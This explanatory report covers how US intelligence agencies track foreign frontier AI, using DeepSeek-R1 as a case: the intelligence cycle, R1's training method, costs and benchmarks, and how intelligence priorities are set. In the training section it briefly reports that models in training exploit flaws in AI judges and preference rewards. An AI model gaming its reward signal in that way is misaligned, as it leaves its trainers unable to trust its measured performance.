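# How intelligence agencies track foreign frontier AI, and why DeepSeek-R1 was a surprise

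## Intelligence work, frontier AI and the DeepSeek-R1 event

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a language model called R1 that anyone could download. DeepSeek (2025) reported that R1 performed on par with o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. *The Sudden Rise of DeepSeek Shakes the Fundamental Logic of AI Investment* (Liu and Qu, 2025) describes DeepSeek as a company under High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund. On 27 January, a week after the release, US technology shares fell sharply. Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, dropped 17% (Fortune, 2025).

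To find out how far foreign AI developers have got, intelligence services can read published research, study satellite images of data centres, intercept communications, talk to people with inside knowledge and test models after release. They are mainly interested in frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their day. DeepSeek-R1 is a useful case because its release startled officials and investors in the United States even though DeepSeek had worked largely in public.

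### From a question to a briefing

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 agencies and offices of the US intelligence community (IC). The IC's *How the IC Works* divides intelligence work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

Suppose the White House wants to know whether a Chinese company could soon match the best American model. In the planning step, the president, the National Security Council and the large departments decide that the question matters. Issue coordinators inside the IC then work out what the agencies need to learn, starting with what they already have. In the collection step, the agencies gather raw intelligence, which nobody has yet examined closely. In the processing step, specialists make it usable by decoding messages, translating broadcasts, preparing images and adding context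 to reports from human sources. A literal translation of a Chinese machine-learning paper would be of little use unless someone who understood the mathematics also read it.

Analysts then combine the material and judge what it means for the United States. Where they find a gap, they ask for more collection. Agencies then disseminate the finished judgment to people who can act on it, for instance in the President's Daily Brief. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists the customers that US law names: the president, the National Security Council, heads of executive departments and agencies, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, senior commanders, and Congress. Their feedback informs the evaluation step, which in practice continues throughout the process.

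These steps are still useful for locating a failure, although critics have objected for years that real intelligence work is far more chaotic. Leaders may never have asked about DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, or they may have asked and the agencies collected nothing useful. The agencies may also have collected a good document that nobody read, or an analyst may have understood it but the report never reached anyone with the power to act. Outsiders would have trouble telling these failures apart, because in each case they would see only that the government was surprised.

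### Where warning fits

Warning means telling decision-makers about a coming development early and clearly enough for them to act. The IC treats it as a part of analysis, to be done "when appropriate". Cynthia Grabo, a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning, thought it needed dedicated analysts, because those who write the daily reports have to focus on the newest information. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) argued that the best warning usually comes from going back over weeks or months of material, including fragments that seemed worthless when they arrived. She also observed that in past crises a minority of analysts, spread across the agencies, had often come closest to the truth, and that adding more people tended to dilute the judgment.

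Her method depends on distinguishing indicators from indications. An indicator is a step that analysts expect an adversary to take before it acts, and they keep a list of such steps to watch for. An indication is information suggesting that the adversary is taking one of them. For AI, the list might include a large purchase of chips, a run of hiring in one speciality or a limited preview of a new model. News that a company had opened such a preview would be an indication.

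Grabo's account of warning only partly fits frontier AI. She mostly kept the term "warning intelligence" for armed action by hostile states, for conflicts that might draw them in and for terrorism. An AI company is not preparing an attack, and it often has commercial reasons to advertise what it is about to do. But one part of her account applies to AI with little change. She wrote that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has received it, so a correct paper left in a file does not count as a warning.

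Even when a warning is received, it may change little. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalled, in a joint report on Chinese AI models, that the House Intelligence Committee had warned in 2012 about network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Mostly small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later faced a bill of billions of dollars to remove it. That warning came from Congress rather than an intelligence agency, but intelligence warnings can go unheeded in the same way.

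*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, stresses that intelligence assesses probabilities, with high, moderate or low confidence, and does not set out to predict specific events. So it would be unfair to fault the agencies for not knowing that R1 would appear on 20 January. A fairer test is whether anyone had told senior officials that a Chinese developer would probably have a competitive model of this type within months.

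The public record may not settle that, because an ordinary intelligence report's silence on a subject is weak evidence that the agency didn't know about it. Grabo recounts that after the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 15 October 1962, the IC could not mention them in any of its usual publications until President Kennedy's speech a week later.

### Kinds of collection, and who does them

Open-source intelligence uses material that anyone may lawfully obtain. For AI, that means papers, code, job advertisements, company filings and press reports. Many US agencies do some of this work, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has a central unit for it.

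Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects, processes and reports it.

Human intelligence is information collected from people. The CIA recruits agents abroad, but according to ODNI, overt collectors do most of the work, including military attachés and officials who debrief travellers and other willing sources. An engineer who talks openly about a former employer can be a human source.

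Imagery intelligence uses pictures from cameras, radar and other sensors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates the satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) turns what they gather into finished products. The official list of six disciplines also includes geospatial intelligence, which combines imagery with maps and other location data, and measurement and signature intelligence, which identifies things by their physical properties. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages the latter.

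Two other members of the IC are relevant to foreign AI. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) counters foreign spying inside the United States, and the Department of Energy has an intelligence office that can call on scientists at the national laboratories.

Tests of released models do not fit neatly into this scheme. A model that anyone can download counts as open-source material, but analyzing it requires running it and designing experiments rather than only reading it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body outside the IC, does much of the US government's public testing.

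### What goes into a frontier model

An agency assessing a foreign AI developer has to know what the developer needs, usually computing power, methods and skilled people.

A language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that together determine what text it produces. Training adjusts those numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of operations, measured in FLOP. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the agencies' yearly public report on threats, states that advanced chips underpin the most advanced AI research and that only a few regions can develop and make them. Chips are also the input that leaves the most physical evidence, since somebody must buy, ship, house and power them. This evidence can appear well before the model does. Mok's *Taking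 Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was already accumulating thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, two years before DeepSeek began.

Methods are the designs and procedures that determine how much capability a developer gets from its chips. They include the structure of the model, the software that keeps the chips in use, and the choice or creation of training data, which some accounts treat as a separate input. In *DeepSeek*, a collection of expert comments compiled by Froman (2025) for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Elbaum singled out DeepSeek's low-level programming of its hardware. The company did not have Nvidia's most powerful chips, so it wrote code to work around the limited speed at which its own chips could move data. Because better methods can make up for fewer chips, within limits, a count of a developer's chips is a much better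 guide to what it can attempt than to what it will achieve.

Mok reports that DeepSeek hired new graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities and let them shape much of their own work. An agency that followed only well-known researchers, or those returning from American laboratories, could easily have overlooked such a team.

Training uses these inputs in two main phases. In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict each word fragment in a vast body of text from the fragments before it. Its error on each fragment is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average error. A probability of 1 gives an error of zero, and the error grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The model picks up grammar, facts and considerable skill at common tasks from trillions of these predictions.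 The result is a general base model that is not yet a good assistant.

**Reinforcement learning** comes later, during what developers call post-training. The model produces its own attempts at a task and learns from their scores. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes a number of solutions, a program checks each final answer, and training adjusts the weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model can learn to check its work or abandon an approach that isn't working, even though nobody has written an example of that behaviour for it to copy.

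DeepSeek credited R1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning with very little labelled data. Elbaum said the process involved no human intervention, which is a little too strong, because people still choose the problems and the scoring rules. Despite the "pure" in its title, VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* quotes the developers describing a round of fine-tuning on prepared data partway through training.

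The two phases leave different evidence for an intelligence agency. A large pretraining run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so an analyst can start from chip sales, buildings and power supply. Reinforcement learning can start from an existing base model. At the time of R1 it generally took far less computing than pretraining, and the hard part was knowing how to do it. Signs of that knowledge are more likely to appear in papers, code, job advertisements and early previews. An analyst cannot tell from a satellite picture of a data centre which phase the chips inside are running. The difference between the phases has since narrowed because developers have put much more computing into reinforcement learning.

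The product of this second phase is often a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, an early version of R1 broke prompts down into steps and, unlike o1, showed those steps to the user. By February 2026 such systems had become a main line of progress, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights their gains in mathematics, coding and science.

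R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. DeepSeek called it "fully open-source" and released it under the MIT License, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use. "Open-weight" is more exact because the company did not publish its training data. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

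Open weights help analysts a great deal, because an agency can run the model on its own machines as often as it likes without the developer seeing its questions. But analysts cannot learn from the weights how many chips the developer owns, what its failed experiments cost or what it is training next.

### Three questions about a foreign developer

An intelligence agency may have to assess what AI a developer has now, what it will have soon, or what the implications are for policy. Evidence that helps with one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

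A developer's current capabilities are the easiest to assess, at least once there is a model to test, though the developer's own claims are a poor guide. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best available American models. Froman and McGuire (2026) discuss the claim in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, where McGuire contrasts it with a joint assessment by the US and British governments. Government testers can assess a released model in this way, but they can't test a stronger one that the company keeps for internal use.

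The IC's public statements offer little forecasting of what a developer will soon have. ODNI calls China the most capable competitor to the United States and says it aims to take over as global AI leader by 2030. It lists China's advantages as a sizeable talent pool, large datasets, government money and foreign partnerships. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that AI has a far larger place in the 2026 assessment than in those of 2024 and 2025. But China's aim for 2030 doesn't show what any company will be able to do next spring. To estimate that, an analyst has to combine uncertain figures for chips with a guess about methods that may exist only inside one laboratory. Warning about R1 would have depended on making such an estimate before January 2025.

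Policy decisions involve questions that no intelligence source can settle. Agencies may assess the probable results of a government's options, but elected leaders and their appointees choose among them. The House Homeland Security Committee found in 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, largely because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. The appropriate response depends as much on how businesses would replace these models as on how capable the models are.

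R1 set off a dispute of this kind over US limits on chip exports to China. Rush Doshi, another contributor to Froman's collection, described two camps. One held that DeepSeek had relied on a covert supply of advanced chips, and that export controls would remain effective because future uses of AI would need more computing power. The other held that the company had obtained chips despite the controls, or innovated around them, and that the controls were a mistake. Doshi thought it too early to weaken the controls. The camps disagreed partly over how many restricted chips DeepSeek had and how it had got them, which neither could learn from R1's weights.

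## What DeepSeek published before R1, and what R1 added

R1's weights did not show what chips they were trained on, but by the time DeepSeek released them, it had been publishing models and papers for more than a year. An outsider using only public sources could have followed most of the company's progress, more easily in Chinese than in English.

### The public trail before R1

In April 2023, before DeepSeek had a model to show, High-Flyer announced that it was going into large AI models. In May its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the Chinese outlet 暗涌Waves a rare interview, published as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). He said the fund had set up a new company, DeepSeek, because the work had no direct connection with finance. These statements showed that a hedge fund with its own AI staff had entered the field, but nothing yet suggested that it would do well.

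DeepSeek's first release, a family of open programming models called DeepSeek Coder, came in November 2023. It showed that the company could train a competent model from scratch, though only in a specialised field, and mostly programmers noticed. Early in 2024, DeepSeek researchers published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1. R1's central algorithm was therefore public nearly a year before the model appeared, although nobody outside the company could have known what it would lead to.

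V2, released in spring 2024, reached a wider public because it was so cheap to use. DeepSeek explained part of the reason in a paper that the research group Epoch AI dates to June 2024 in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. A language model keeps a record of the text so far as it writes, and V2 compressed that record, which made the model cheaper to run. The low price therefore had a technical explanation that competitors could study, and was not necessarily a subsidy. A price war with Chinese rivals followed. In July, Liang gave a second long interview to the same outlet, and in MR Online's translation he called his part in the price war an accident. The interviewer, Lily Yu, described DeepSeek as the most discreet of China's seven large-model start-ups.

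On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek released a public preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite, through a chat window. OpenAI had released its own first reasoning model, o1-preview, only ten weeks earlier. DeepSeek did not publish the weights or the method with the preview, but it showed publicly that a Chinese company had a working reasoning model.

A week later the newsletter ChinaTalk published an annotated translation of Yu's interview as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* (2024). ChinaTalk called DeepSeek the Chinese AI lab to watch and said its R1 model had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests. That was a little generous, since DeepSeek had shown only a preview of R1 and OpenAI had not yet released the full o1. The translation also reported that High-Flyer paid for everything and that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. Liang named the American bans on advanced chips, rather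 than money, as his main difficulty.

DeepSeek released V3, the general model on which R1 was built, on 26 December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is unusually detailed, giving the model's size, the amount of training text, the number and type of chips and the hours they ran. It also states that DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the outputs of "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models". Anyone who read that passage knew, almost four weeks before R1's release, that DeepSeek already had a working model of that type.

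Some specialists with a professional or personal interest in the subject were following DeepSeek before R1. Kevin Xu, an investor who had worked at GitHub, told ChinaTalk in *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next* that he had written about the V3 paper just after New Year. Xu also thought the release dates showed little interest in publicity, since V3 came out the day after Christmas and R1 on the day of President Trump's inauguration. On 31 December a technology blog relayed ChinaTalk's account under the sceptical title *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024). Chip analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis had been discussing the company for months, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates*. The specialists' attention is not evidence that officials were reading the same material.

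### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1's method and weights were not public before 20 January. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and a revised version later that year added many of the details.

DeepSeek started from the V3 base model, a "mixture of experts" with 671 billion parameters. Most of these are divided into blocks called experts, and the model uses only 37 billion parameters for any one fragment of text. In most layers of the network, a routing component sends each fragment to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that handles every fragment. The cost of training depends mainly on the parameters in use, so this design lets the model store a lot of knowledge at a fraction of the usual cost. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion fragments and saved more by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process.

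The base model matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already. If the model never solves a problem, it never receives a reward for it. Epoch AI judged that getting a good, cheap and fast base model was most of the difficulty in making R1 work.

DeepSeek's researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without worked examples of reasoning. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. A mathematical answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. They also chose not to use a second AI model to judge the reasoning, because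 a model in training tends to find and exploit such a judge's flaws.

The scoring algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. If *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, its score, or "advantage", is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward, excluding the reward for format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. On an easier problem, where 15 answers are right, each right answer scores only about +0.26, because success is less informative there. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, the algorithm has no difference to learn from. It therefore learns mostly from problems that the model can solve some of the time.

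Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. Let *ρᵢ* be the probability of answer *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each answer, training tries to raise

min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1−ε, 1+ε)·*Aᵢ*) − β*D*,

averaged over the group. The clip function holds the ratio within fixed limits, so there is nothing to gain from making one lucky answer enormously more likely in a single step. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The usual algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out, and that network is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces it with the group average, which saves a great deal of memory and computing.

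R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 answers per problem. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to review its own work. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed Nature version of the R1 paper, presents these changes as arising from within the model. That is broadly right, since nobody wrote the strategies for it, but the researchers also doubled the permitted answer length after about 8,200 steps, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to that change. The model's use of the word "wait", which they highlight as a sign of reflection, also rose steeply around the same time.

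R1-Zero was good at mathematics and unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning, and it was weak at ordinary writing. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and added four stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning. They had taken solutions from R1-Zero and used human annotators and V3 to rewrite them.
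2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the resulting model write many solutions and kept the correct ones. They used about 600,000 of these, along with some 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks, to fine-tune the base model afresh.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests. For the general requests, other models trained on preference and safety data supplied the rewards. The researchers used those preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them.

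This extra work raised the AIME score only slightly, from 77.9% for R1-Zero to 79.8% for the finished R1, and the score fell to 59% after the first stage before recovering. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another AI model judges answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. So reinforcement learning on checkable problems had produced nearly all of the mathematical ability, and the later stages mostly turned the model into a product people would want to use.

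### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released on 17 December 2024.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
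| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The two models were close in mathematics and competitive programming, the areas DeepSeek's rewards had covered best. R1 was clearly behind on obscure facts and Aider's code-editing tasks. DeepSeek's researchers conceded that R1 had improved little on V3 in software engineering, because tests in that field run slowly and the team had done little reinforcement learning on it. R1 also couldn't use tools like a search engine or a calculator.

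DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports instead of testing the two models side by side. Epoch AI found o1 ahead on 6 of the 11 measures that had scores for both models. It suspected that o1 was slightly better overall, since companies tend to publish the results that flatter them.

Some of the test questions may also have been in R1's training data. The AIME 2024 problems appeared in February 2024, and V3's training text ran to July. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but admitted that this could not catch paraphrases. R1's score of 78.8% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is more reassuring, because those problems came out after V3's training text ended. Outside users also rated R1 highly on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24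 January it tied for first place with o1 and a Google model, after the site had adjusted for length and formatting.

The largest difference was in price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's profit margin, although R1 may also have been somewhat cheaper to run.

### The $5.6 million and the $294,000

Much of the excitement in January 2025 was about a training cost of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure for V3 in December, but many reports, including Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, attributed it to R1. DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1's own training until 17 September 2025, in the supplement to the Nature article. DeepSeek calculated both figures by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

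| Training stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

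The supplement's figures are consistent with one another. DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, which gives the 101,000 and 41,000 chip-hours in the table. Because R1 was trained from the V3 base model, the fairest single figure for the training runs behind it is the sum of the V3 and R1 totals, about $5.87 million.

Outsiders who checked the V3 figure found it believable. Epoch AI used the size of the model and the amount of training text to conclude that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of that design. It was less accurate about R1, for which it estimated around $1 million before DeepSeek had disclosed anything. It had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each training step, and assumed about 65,000 when the true number was 512. Its cost estimate was still only three or four times too high, probably because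 the real run got much less work out of each chip-hour than Epoch AI had assumed.

Both figures exclude some of what DeepSeek spent to become able to build R1. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its total left out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data, which would include failed runs. The R1 total omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which the company ran on older A100 chips. V3's post-training cost only $10,000 for 5,000 chip-hours, but it used outputs from an R1-type model, and those hours could hardly have covered training that model too.

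The $6 million also excludes salaries and the cost of buying hardware. The $2 rental price is only a convention, because DeepSeek ran its own data centre and had to buy its chips. *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025) made this point on 28 January, the day after the market fell, describing the $6 million as almost certainly a marginal cost. The figure is useful for estimating the cost of one more training run for a company that already owns the chips and employs the team, but it is of little use for estimating what a newcomer would have to spend.

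### Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending

The best-known rival estimate, about 300 times larger, came from SemiAnalysis on 31 January 2025. It estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, that operating them had cost or would cost a further $944 million, and that the company had access to roughly 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Wccftech's *AI markets were deceived to believe in DeepSeek low training costs* gives the breakdown as about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, plus H20s. The H800 and H20 are weaker versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so this mix is much less powerful than the 50,000 H100s that some people claimed DeepSeek had. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021.

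This estimate and DeepSeek's figure could both be true, although headlines treated the estimate as a refutation. DeepSeek reported the cost of one training run on 2,048 chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of everything the company could use. If the fleet had 50,000 chips, V3's entire training was equivalent to running all of them for about 56 hours. The SemiAnalysis figures work out to $32,000 a chip, including servers. At that price, the V3 cluster would have cost about $65 million to buy, more than ten times the published training cost.

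The $1.6 billion figure, however, is much less certain than the $5.6 million. Anyone can check DeepSeek's reported training hours against the model's published design, as Epoch AI did, but DeepSeek had not published a full inventory of its chips. SemiAnalysis itself said DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer and that they were used for trading as well as AI, so some of the spending belongs to High-Flyer. The H100s are the most doubtful part of the estimate, since US rules barred their sale to China and nobody outside DeepSeek has shown how it would have got them. Most press reports that repeated the $1.6 billion relied on SemiAnalysis's estimate and added no evidence.

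### What R1 showed about Chinese capability

R1 was strong evidence that a Chinese developer could reproduce a new American method quickly. In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider 2025), Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after years in charge of policy research there, said that R1 had taken about two months to follow o1. That fits the gap between the previews of o1 and R1, in September and November 2024. The full R1 came four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI compared the underlying base models and put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. Estimates of the capability lag, the time one developer takes to reach a level another has already reached, therefore depend on which models are compared and should specify them.

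V3 was also good evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency. Llama 3 70B, an open model from the American company Meta, took about twice as much computing to train and did considerably worse on tests. Epoch AI attributed the difference mainly to better design, most of which DeepSeek had developed in the open during 2024. Suspicions that R1 had learned its reasoning from OpenAI's outputs weakened this evidence only slightly. DeepSeek denied to Nature's referees that it had done this. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method was good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

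R1 matched o1, the model OpenAI was selling, but this did not show that China had caught up. OpenAI had already announced a successor, o3, which early reports described as far better. Brundage thought R1 was an early step in a method that nobody had yet scaled up, and that companies with more chips could take it further.

DeepSeek bought most of its chips while their sale to China was still legal, according to Sheehan and Winter-Levy, and export controls began to have a real effect only in October 2023. R1 was therefore a poor test of what a Chinese company could do once the controls had taken hold, and it did not show that chips had stopped mattering. But it did count against the most ambitious hope for the controls, that they would keep China from training any highly capable model.

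It is harder to judge how much one company's success showed about the rest of the country. Xu warned against generalising from DeepSeek because it was so unusual. A hedge fund financed it, it was under no pressure to earn money, and its staff could try odd ideas without waiting weeks for chips. Yet Alibaba, a much more conventional company, had also released a reasoning model, QwQ, by then. Brundage thought R1 was probably the better of the two, but it was already difficult to treat DeepSeek as a fluke when two such different companies had built reasoning models.

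## Who watches foreign AI in the US government, and how priorities are set

Analysts could have followed DeepSeek before R1 without spies or satellites, but someone had to decide that the company deserved their time more than missiles or Taiwan did. The US government makes such choices through a formal system of priorities.

### How a subject becomes a priority

President George W. Bush created the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF) in a directive he signed on 24 February 2003. The NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an internal newsletter article that Edward Snowden later leaked, explains that the framework contains a matrix that links intelligence issues to places or organisations. Under ODNI's *ICD 204* (2007), an early version of the rules, the president approved a list of topics, and officials then gave a priority to each country or non-state actor relevant to a topic.

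The current rules, in ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, date from January 2021. They work roughly as follows:

1. The president and the national security adviser choose the top-tier priorities.
2. Cabinet secretaries, agency heads and senior intelligence managers propose others, based on what they need to know and where they see gaps.
3. A senior official called an intelligence topic expert settles the competing proposals within each topic and makes a recommendation to the director of national intelligence (DNI).
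4. The DNI approves the priorities. Only the DNI can change them, either on the president's orders, after a routine review, or at any time to deal with an emerging issue.

The power to change intelligence priorities at any time is important for AI because models can advance significantly between scheduled updates. In 2007, ODNI updated the priorities matrix every six months. DeepSeek released the full R1 model two months after its preview.

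Every priority has a code, which agencies attach to their collection requirements and programmes of analysis. The priorities also inform budgets. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence. But giving a subject a high priority does not itself add satellites or analysts. The number of people who can follow a Chinese paper on reinforcement learning is more or less fixed in any given year, so when the DNI raises the priority of one subject, others get less attention.

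### Why DeepSeek probably ranked low

The matrix is secret, so nobody outside the government knows whether it included DeepSeek before January 2025. But the rules suggest that a company like DeepSeek would have struggled to rank high.

China was certainly in the matrix, and Chinese military technology very probably had a high priority. To study a company under that heading, an analyst would have needed to connect it with the armed forces, and DeepSeek had no known military role. The framework also depends on requests from customers. A cabinet secretary who had never heard of DeepSeek would not have asked about it, so the proposal to study it would have had to come from an analyst inside the IC who already knew the company well enough to argue for it. ODNI also directs officials to weigh the value of an intelligence activity against the risks if it becomes known. Before R1, the value of spying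 on a small private company would have looked slight.

Public comments from a CIA official and an outside advocate also suggest that the IC paid too little attention to technological and economic targets. In July 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported an interview in which Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the IC had historically not monitored these targets well enough. He added that President Trump and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, wanted a cultural shift. The remark about monitoring is the reporter's paraphrase. Ellis had access to the secret record, but he had little reason to defend it because his administration had mostly inherited it. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief soon after R1, similarly complains that most collection and analysis still went to traditional security threats rather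 than economic competitiveness. The article gives no figures to support this claim, and it argues for more spending on technology intelligence.

A low priority for DeepSeek might not have mattered if Chinese AI as a whole had ranked high enough. The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts could have started from local policy. Hangzhou had China's largest computing voucher scheme, which reimbursed model developers for up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. That would have been a reason to look closely at companies there. The link to DeepSeek is easier to see in hindsight, because an analyst who followed the vouchers might well have stopped at Alibaba, which is also based in Hangzhou.

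### Instructions from presidents and Congress

Between October 2024 and June 2026, two presidents and Congress produced five documents that bear on the problem.

| Date | Document | Status | Main point on foreign AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) | Presidential directive until June 2026 | Improve intelligence on foreign threats to the US AI industry |
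| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy plan, not law | Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects |
| December 2025 | Intelligence authorization act, fiscal year 2026 | Law | Ban DeepSeek from IC systems; write a strategy for sharing intelligence on emerging technology |
| May 2026 | Intelligence authorization bill, fiscal year 2027 | Still a bill in August 2026 | Assess the risks before the US licenses AI exports |
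| June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) | Presidential directive; replaced NSM-25 | Give priority to collection and analysis on foreign AI |

Three months before R1's release, President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It gave the National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review the president's intelligence priorities and the NIPF, in order to better identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI and related industries such as chips. A White House fact sheet, archived by the American Presidency Project, described competitors' operations against the US AI sector as a "top-tier intelligence priority".

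An agency following this instruction would have looked for a Chinese spy copying OpenAI's weights, but would have had much less reason to look at a Chinese company training a good model of its own. The two subjects overlap somewhat, since investigators who learn what a foreign company is trying to steal also learn what it lacks. But the public text contains no order to track foreign developers' progress. The closest it comes is an economic assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantage, which Biden assigned to his economic advisers. The memorandum also had a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, which may have gone further.

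The timing was unlucky too. The 90 days ran out on 22 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek released R1 and Trump took office.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed the gap that R1 had exposed much more directly. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, calls on the government to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. It assigns the work to the IC, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. This wording would cover DeepSeek, because it includes any foreign frontier AI project that may affect national security, even one without a military sponsor.

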